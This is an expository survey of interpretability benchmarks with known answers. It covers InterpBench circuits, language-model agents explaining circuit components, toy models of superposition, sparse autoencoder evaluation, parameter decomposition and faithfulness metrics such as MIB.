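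Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The 3x + 2 example suggests how both points could be right. If B always outputs 2, swapping or averaging its output has no effect, but zeroing it lowers every answer by 2. B carries no information about the input, but the answer is wrong without it. Whether B belongs in the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include everything needed to produce the output or only the parts that respond to the input. The InterpBench keys use the second definition.

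This cannot explain what happened when Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages, because an average preserves a constant. Accuracy stayed above 90% in only seven of the 16 models. For `frac_prevs`, it fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original to count as correct, and was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1. The circuit in the answer key would therefore get a poor faithfulness score in its own model.

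One likely reason is that training had disturbed only one component outside the circuit at a time. When several are disturbed together, small, individually harmless effects may add up, and later components receive combinations of activations that did not occur in training. Gupta and colleagues cite these new combinations as the reason and expect the same problem in ordinary models.

### How natural are the models?

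The weights of InterpBench models look like those of ordinarily trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of the three `frac_prevs` transformers using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The compiled transformer scored 6.87 against the ordinarily trained one, and the strictly trained transformer scored 0.16.

They also compared how the models respond to circuit discovery by running ACDC, the edge-deleting method from the previous section, at many thresholds. Each time, they replaced the components ACDC rejected with their averages and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of strictly trained and ordinary models had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled and ordinary models. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in compiled models, as expected if their tidiness helps.

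The "ordinary" models in these comparisons are small transformers trained on the same toy tasks, so the results are weak evidence about language models. Another measurement in the paper shows a large difference between an InterpBench model and GPT-2 small. When Gupta and colleagues swapped components in GPT-2 small on the name task, those in the hand-made circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, and those outside it 0.9%. The second figure excludes the first MLP layer, which isn't in the circuit but changed the answer 99.9% of the time. In the InterpBench model for the same task, a typical circuit component changed the answer 99% of the time, and one outside the circuit almost never did. GPT-2 small seems to spread the work over many partly redundant components, whereas strict training concentrates it in a few, which makes the circuit much easier to identify.

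### Which methods find the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models. They scored each method in the same way as in the tests on compiled models. The table compares ACDC with the other four:

| Method | How it works | p-value against ACDC | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | learns by gradient descent which components to keep, with a penalty that favours keeping few | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
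| Edgewise subnetwork probing | does the same for edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching | uses gradients to estimate, for all edges at once, how much replacing each would matter | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | averages the gradients over several points instead of using one | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the probability that a random score from ACDC is better than a random score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

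ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which earlier tests on hand-made circuits could not establish. It also beat the edgewise version of subnetwork probing, by a statistically significant but very small margin. Plain attribution patching did badly, but with integrated gradients it could not be distinguished from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this version is as good as ACDC on these tasks, which is a little too strong because 16 models may be too few to reveal a modest difference. On a model that checks whether words have an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC, and nobody has explained why.

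Plain attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right output. Small gradients provide little signal to a method that relies on them. Averaging over several points could help, as it does for the function that goes flat after x = 1. Language models don't go through strict training, so plain attribution patching might do better on them.

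A method can fail on InterpBench because of a peculiarity that only the built models have. This complicates the case for InterpBench as a minimum standard, because Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in these small, single-task models will not give faithful results on the largest language models.

The answer keys also go no finer than whole heads and MLP layers. Strict training constrains a head's output but not how the head computes it. The answer key is the same whether a head works mainly through the positions it attends to, through what it copies from them, or through both. All five methods work at a finer level, treating a head's queries, keys and values (which determine where it attends and what it copies) separately. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a whole head as found if a method found any of the three.

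Making the models bigger or more varied is difficult. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers in which several circuits share one MLP layer, hoping to get neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do. They released the models without testing whether this happened. Another obstacle is that training can sample only a few of the possible swaps, since a model with 20 unpaired components has more than a million combinations of them to swap. Gupta later said the project was "not really" useful and that "things don't scale."

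### From finding a circuit to explaining it

A list of components doesn't show what each one does. Researchers usually work that out by hand, but several groups have tried using language models to do it.

An early test of this idea was *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a collection of more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. One function, for example, returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. A language model agent ran each function on inputs it chose and then described it. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed exceptions like the one for South America. FIND tests only explanations of behaviour, because the agents saw each function's inputs and outputs but not its internal steps.

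Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to test explanations of the internal steps. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, they present AgenticInterpBench, which covers 84 circuits with 163 components. They left out the name task because a language model might remember the published answer. For every other circuit, they traced each trained component back to the line of the program it stands for, wrote a short note on its role, and gave it one of five labels:

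| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms the value at each position, e.g. doubles it | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | merges two or more earlier results | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | detects a property, e.g. whether a token is "x" | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | summarises several positions, e.g. as a count or fraction | attention | 32 |
| Router | moves content from one position to another | attention | 11 |

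The agent receives the list of components and some example inputs and outputs. For each component in turn, it records the activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it with an experiment such as a swap or an ablation. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three per component. At the end it labels and describes every component and states what the whole circuit does.

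Khan and colleagues ran this procedure with four language models. Two of these models also graded the written answers, and the lower of their two grades counted. On a sample of answers, the grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
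| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The best label score, 79%, is less impressive than it looks because an agent could score 64% without any experiment. Always answering "mapper" would score 44%, since 72 of the 163 components are mappers. An agent can also see whether a component is an MLP layer or an attention head, which helps predict its label. It would reach 64%, or 104 correct labels, by answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head. Qwen scored 67%, only about three points higher. The component descriptions are harder to guess, and the best score on them was 0.59.

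The 83% for task descriptions should be read with similar caution, because an agent could often infer the task from the examples of inputs and outputs. Its instructions were to trust the examples if they conflicted with what it had found inside the model. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did with the same language model, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the transformer.

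Proposing hypotheses was not the main difficulty. In a sample of 17 components, 94% of the hypotheses from each of the three stronger models followed fully from what the agent had observed. More failures came later, when agents designed tests that covered only part of a hypothesis, wrote code that crashed, or used up their three attempts. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. (Human annotators agreed only moderately on how good a test was, so that ranking is less certain than the others.)

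The reference answer can be less certain for explanations than for circuits. In one disputed case, an agent described the attention head in `frac_prevs` as attending mainly to positions with an "x". The agent got only partial credit because the program averages evenly over all positions so far. But Khan and colleagues took the reference description from the program, and strict training doesn't force the trained head to use the program's attention pattern. We could tell whether the agent was wrong only by examining the trained head itself.

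Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit that earlier research had identified for adding three numbers. Because no program specifies the components' roles in this model, they worked out the roles of ten components by hand, with ablations and swaps. They deliberately included components that seem to carry the answer but have little effect on it.

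Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. One component was a head that passes on the third number only when two other heads are disabled. Claude first took it for a main route, found that removing it alone did no harm, and then showed that it mattered once the other two were removed. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had been narrowly the best at describing the built models, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but Gemini's lead on the built models did not predict its result on this one.

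## What do toy models with known features reveal?

Many interpretability methods look for the features that a model stores in its activations, such as "this text is in French". These are smaller units than the heads and MLP layers in InterpBench's answer keys. Researchers test these methods on small networks and artificial activations whose features they chose themselves.

Many neurons, meaning single numbers in a layer's activations, respond to several unrelated things instead of standing for one feature each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer with 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model that uses these extra directions can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning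 that anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

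L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all inputs and features. Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, which sets how heavily an error on that feature counts.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Take W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are then ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁′ | x₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
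| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. If both equal 1, they cancel and the network loses both.

How well sharing the dimension works depends on how often both features are active at once. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1%. The alternative, W = (1, 0), keeps the first feature perfectly but loses the second whenever it is active, on 10% of inputs. With equal importance and zero biases, the average loss is about 0.003 for sharing the dimension and 0.033 for giving it to one feature.

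If both features were always active, sharing would do worse than storing only the first feature. Storing the first and setting the second one's bias to its average of ½ would give an average loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for sharing with W = (1, −1) and zero biases.

As features became rarer, trained networks switched abruptly from giving each stored feature its own dimension to storing more features than they had dimensions. In a network with two dimensions and five features of different importance, the two most important features each got their own dimension when all features were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

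In such a network, an interpretability method's results can be checked against the columns of W. Elhage and colleagues had to make up the features because nobody had a true list, and they thought it very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover feature directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results:

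â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each learned direction, together with its number, is called a latent. In the original design, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Neither term includes the true features. Researchers hope that the loss is lowest when the few directions used to rebuild the activations are the ones that the model itself uses.

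With artificial activations they can check, because they know every true direction and when it was active. Three kinds of score are common:

- **Directions.** Cosine similarity measures how closely a learned direction matches a true one. Some researchers take the closest learned direction for each true one, while others allow each learned direction only one partner. The second rule is stricter. A direction halfway between two true ones at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with both, but can count for only one of them.
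- **Activity.** A latent can serve as a detector for the feature it matches best. Suppose "dog" is active on 100 inputs and its latent on 90, of which 72 really contain a dog. The latent's precision is 72/90, or 80%, and its recall is 72/100, or 72%. The F1 score combines the two and is 0.76 here.
- **Reconstruction.** Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It needs no answer key, so researchers can also compute it for ordinary models.

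*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, described an early test on artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers were slightly surprised that a simple SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. It worked with sparsity penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten and with up to eight times as many latents as features.

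They also found that when the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly, so reconstruction error alone was not enough to tell whether it had succeeded. Later work confirmed this. Their results on a small language model differed enough from the toy results that they called for more experiments.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

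Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, noted that such tests had usually involved about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the advantage of matching the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

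When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE designs explained at least 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, although it is closely related to BatchTopK. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents on every input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule left TopK less room to find other solutions.

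In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most of the features and still explain much of the variance.

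In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with more of the structure they expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active too. Features with the same parent exclude each other, so "dog" and "bird" can't both be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with only 4,096 latents because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

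Reconstruction quality again poorly predicted how well an SAE recovered the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, had the highest explained variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the input better but recovered the features less well, apparently because they could exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input, reconstructed it poorly, but their latents matched the true features best.

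The best F1 score was about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.974. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since each classifier had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1 score, whereas a latent counted as active at any value above zero. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

An answer key can also test the scores that researchers use when they have none. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect one made from the true directions and true activity. With one-to-one matching, the trained SAEs had average cosines from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin then applied artificial versions of three standard scores:

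- **Sparse probing** measures how well a few latents can predict a property. It tracked the true quality reasonably well, but nearly all the SAEs scored above 0.99 on single features at the usual setting, so it could hardly separate good ones from mediocre ones.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** measures whether deleting latents damages the classifier for one property and spares those for related properties. At the usual setting, it had practically no correlation with how well the directions matched.
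- **Spurious correlation removal** measures whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, for instance one trained only on male doctors. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). Their other parts still learned, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that an earlier test on GPT-2 small's name task distinguished SAEs with random directions from trained ones. But a good result on the first three tests is weak evidence that an SAE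 has found the model's features.

### When the wrong dictionary is cheaper

An SAE can miss the truth even if its training succeeds completely. Suppose feature A is "animal" and feature B is "dog", so B occurs only with A. Their directions, *a* and *b*, have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is *a* for a cat and *a* + *b* for a dog. Compare two dictionaries:

| | True: *a* and *b* | Alternative: *a* and (*a* + *b*)/√2 |
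|---|---|---|
| Active latents for a cat | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents for a dog | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations for a dog | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the alternative has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values. Across 100 pictures of animals, 20 of them dogs, the true dictionary activates 120 latents and the alternative activates 100. Training with a sparsity penalty should therefore tend toward the alternative.

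The alternative dictionary works only because B never occurs alone. To reconstruct *b* by itself, it would have to subtract *a*, and an SAE's activations cannot be negative.

The alternative does badly when checked against the known features. Its second direction has a cosine of 0.71 with *b*, so "dog" would not count as recovered under the 0.8 threshold. Its first direction is exactly right, but the latent does not activate on any dog, so its recall for "animal" is 80%. Anyone who labelled it "animal" after looking at the pictures that activate it would be wrong about the other 20%. Chanin and other colleagues had earlier named this failure feature absorption, because the "dog" latent absorbs part of the "animal" latent's role.

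Matryoshka SAEs are meant to address this by making the early part of their dictionary reconstruct the input without the later, more specialised latents, so "animal" has to be active for dogs as well. Shi and colleagues report that this design cut one measure of absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05. The measure concerns latents for the first letter of a word, which can fail to activate on particular words that begin with that letter.

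Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe a different failure in *Feature Hedging* (2025), which affects SAEs with too few latents. Suppose there is a single latent, active whenever A is, and B accompanies A 20% of the time. If the latent's direction is *a* + *tb*, the average squared error is

0.8t² + 0.2(1 − t)²

The reconstruction error is smallest at t = 0.2, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.2 for the correct direction *a*. The best reconstruction therefore mixes a little "dog" into "animal". The same happens with features that are only correlated. In one experiment, the second feature was active 20% of the time when the first was and 10% of the time otherwise. With a weak sparsity penalty, the single latent mixed the two. Either making the penalty 100 times stronger or adding a second latent prevented this.

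Sparsity therefore reduces hedging but causes absorption. Adding latents eliminates hedging, at least in the two-feature case, but doesn't lower the true dictionary's loss in the animal example.

These calculations describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In some settings, up to half of the features could occur only with a partner. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary or contained a latent that merged a pair in the predicted way. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but even in the best setting, only 3.6% of features had a learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to them.

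The SAEs had found a third kind of solution. With no pairs, an input had about 8 active features, but the SAE used about 123 latents to represent it (counting even extremely weak activations). Using so many directions in a 64-dimensional space makes accurate reconstruction easy. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and a more common way of training also made almost no difference. All of these SAEs used the original penalty on the sum of activations. Newer designs have largely replaced that penalty, so the result may not apply to them.

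### Models that play board games

Unlike artificial activations, which come from a formula, those of a model trained on board games are learned, but the state of the board still provides a list of properties to look for. Shi and colleagues describe the main test of this kind, which Adam Karvonen and others carried out in 2024. The transformers learned to continue written records of chess or Othello games without ever seeing a board. Knowing where the pieces are helps a model predict legal moves.

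The test used two scores. Coverage asks how well the best single latent detects each property, such as a knight on a particular square. Board reconstruction takes every latent that is right at least 95% of the time about some property and uses them together to rebuild the board in new games. The results for chess were:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
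| SAEs trained on a random, untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs found something the transformer had learned, since the same procedure found almost nothing in an untrained one. But they missed much of what classifiers trained on labels could read from the same activations. The gap between the SAEs' two scores suggests that many latents were narrower than the properties on the list. For example, if one latent detects a knight on f3 early in the game and another detects it later, neither covers the property well, but together they can show what is on the square.

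A high score doesn't always mean the model tracks the board. In an early layer, where classifiers found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction because pieces are often on their starting squares. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

The network doesn't necessarily use the properties on the list. It needs some of the information to predict legal moves, but the rules of chess don't determine how it stores that information. A transformer could track "my piece" and "my opponent's piece" instead of white and black, or store common arrangements of several pieces as single features. An SAE that correctly found those features would score lower because they aren't on the list. The network may also use other unlisted features and ignore some listed ones. On 6 of 15 strategic concepts, even classifiers trained with labels did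 noticeably worse, as did the SAEs, perhaps because the model barely represents those concepts.

The classifiers' score of 0.98 shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read, but a later layer might not read it. Testing this would require changing the representation of a square and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. The list is therefore a better reference for what information a model represents than for the units in which it computes.

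The list was still useful for comparing SAEs. Those with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, a difference that scores computed without the board did not show.

### Splitting the weights instead

An SAE describes what a model stores, but not how the weights compute it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try to split the weights themselves into mechanisms. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components that meet three conditions:

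- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** only a few components are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as few directions and layers as possible.

The network with two features and one dimension shows why it is not enough for the components to add up to the weights. Its weights, W = (1, −1), can be split into (1, 0) + (0, −1) or into (½, −½) + (½, −½). When an input contains only x₁, the output depends only on the first component of the first split, whereas the second split requires both components for every input. APD should therefore produce the first split, which gives each feature its own mechanism.

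To find the components, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one matters for the current input. It then runs the network with only the highest-ranked components and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Braun and colleagues tested it on three kinds of toy model. On the model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, it recovered a component for each feature, with a small error.

Braun and colleagues' second toy model had 50 neurons and had to compute 100 functions, the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, both in this model and in the third, which spread the same task over several layers.

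The answer key for the second model was probably wrong. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on the APD paper, examined the model again with others. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network's random embedding let the inputs leak into one another. As a result, the task was secretly

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

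where M is an unintended matrix that mixes the inputs. The network's advantage depended on M and vanished when they removed it. APD may still have described the weights correctly, but its success on this model is no longer good evidence that it can separate functions that share neurons.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) presents a repaired model. Without the mixing, a network trained on ordinary squared error computed half of the functions and dropped the others. Raising the errors to the fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, and the network then spread its errors across all 100 functions. Shi and colleagues report that each function uses 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one input's activity pattern to the neurons for another, the strongest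 output moved with it in every pair they tried.

Much better evidence supports the answer key for the repaired model, but the researchers had to reverse-engineer the network to get it. As with the compressed Tracr model, choosing the task did not determine which mechanism training would produce.

Bushnaq and colleagues followed APD with stochastic parameter decomposition, a method that needs less compute. It splits each weight matrix into the simplest possible pieces and shrinks the pieces that seem not to matter by random amounts. If a mechanism uses several pieces, they then have to be grouped together. Shi and colleagues note that the right groups were already known in the toy tests, so those tests did not check whether the method could find them.

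A third version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), deletes the pieces in the most damaging combinations it can find instead of at random. It split about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 pieces. In runs that allowed between half and four times that many, the number of pieces in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, according to Shi and colleagues. This is reassuring, because a method that split real mechanisms arbitrarily would probably use more pieces when allowed more. But a long enough search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. The researchers also couldn't check whether the pieces in use were the right ones, because this was an ordinary trained model whose true mechanisms were unknown.

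### What the artificial data take for granted

In SynthSAEBench and the other sets of artificial activations, each activation is a sum of directions, each with its own strength, and only a few are active at once. SAEs rest on the assumption that activations have this structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this match as an advantage because an SAE that fails when the assumption holds exactly is very unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may hold only roughly.

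Some information may not fit a single direction. For example, a model could store the day of the week as a point on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The circle needs two dimensions. An SAE could cover it with seven or more directions, and it is unclear how many an answer key should list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to add such shapes to their data but expect scoring to be difficult.

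Even when features are single directions, the designer of a toy model has to decide how many there are, how often each occurs and which ones occur together. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes artificial data with up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, all independent and equally frequent, while SynthSAEBench arranges features in trees and gives them unequal frequencies. Such choices can affect how well a method appears to work. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when they changed only how often the features occurred.

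Artificial data can also be harder than real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Even ten trillion randomly placed features would overlap less in a model with at least 6,000 dimensions. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of this overlap might therefore do better on a large language model, if the model's features are directions at all.

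## Do the scores used on ordinary models pick the right circuit when it is known?

Researchers who find a circuit in an ordinary language model usually check it with a faithfulness score, computed with everything outside the circuit ablated. Many search programs also use such scores to decide which connections to keep, so a flawed score can distort both the search and the check. Researchers can test the score itself on synthetic models by seeing whether the known circuit scores higher than a wrong one of the same size. Chanin's test of SAE scores, which included a perfect SAE, worked in much the same way.

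### One name for many measurements

Geng and colleagues use a common version of the score. For a given prompt, let pᵢ be the probability that the whole model gives to answer *i*, and qᵢ the probability that the circuit gives it. The faithfulness of a circuit S is

F(S) = −(average over prompts of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ))

The sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the whole model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, while the circuit gives them 60% and 40%. The sum is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, so F is −0.23, compared with 0 for a circuit that matches the model's probabilities exactly.

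The formula doesn't specify how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, or learned features |
| What to replace | a part's whole output, its connection to one later part, or a full path from input to output |
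| Replacement value | zero, noise, an average, or the value on another input |
| Token positions | all, or only some |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt |
| Target | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their GPT-2 circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating a connection changes what only one later component receives.

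Such choices can change what the circuit has to do. The averages that Wang and colleagues used preserve the grammar of the sentences, so a circuit can leave out the components that handle grammar and still score well. If they had used zeros, the circuit would have had to include those components. Miller and colleagues found that scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to these details, and concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits. But they didn't know the correct circuits, so they could not say which version of the score was right.

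### A benchmark with one known circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make results comparable by fixing most of these choices. The first of its two tracks is for methods that find circuits. It covers 11 combinations of task and ordinary language model, from the name task in GPT-2 small to school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. It also includes one transformer trained to follow a known circuit for the name task, as in InterpBench.

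Ordinary models get a faithfulness score based on a ratio. Let *m* measure how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. Then

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the whole model has a ratio of 1. MIB computes the ratio for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and summarises the results in two ways. The first is the average of f, for which higher is better. The second is the average distance of f from 1, for which 0 is best.

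The two summaries can disagree because f can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer, it may favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. On the name task in Gemma 2 2B, one method's average was 3.20. Its circuits do the task well but do not reproduce how strongly the model favours the right name.

For the built model, Mueller and colleagues could instead score how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the model's other connections, as in the tests on compiled models. The table shows those scores alongside the average distance from 1 on the name task in two ordinary models.

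| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, which replaces each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, at the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
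| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, at each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, which ablate nothing | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes score poorly on both ordinary models, but on the known circuit they tie with integrated gradients at the inputs, the method Mueller and colleagues rate best overall. Mueller and colleagues also conclude that replacement values from other prompts work better than averages, which they expected because the faithfulness test itself uses values from other prompts. On the known circuit, however, averages do slightly better.

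This doesn't prove that the faithfulness scores are wrong, because each column is about a different model, and a method could do well on GPT-2 small and badly on the built one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone. The known circuit is also a small sample. The random ranking scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5 or so, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. A direct test would need both measurements for the same circuits in the same model, but MIB reports only one of them for each model.

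### Variables that may not be there

MIB's second track has no known answers. It tests methods that look for a variable inside a model, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. Each test swaps in the value the variable would have on another input. For example, if the model runs on 17 + 25 but the carry is set to 0, its value for 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

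The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations by training on such swaps. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain dimensions of the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the variable was a city's continent, distributed alignment search averaged 75%, sparse autoencoder features 64% and plain dimensions 68%.

A low score in this track can mean that the method failed or that the model lacks the variable. Every method did badly on the carry in Gemma 2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues point out that the model may not have a carry variable. High scores can also mislead. In Llama, some swaps seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers, but in those examples the carry always changed with the tens digit of the answer. The effect disappeared with randomly chosen pairs of sums, so the method had probably found the tens digit.

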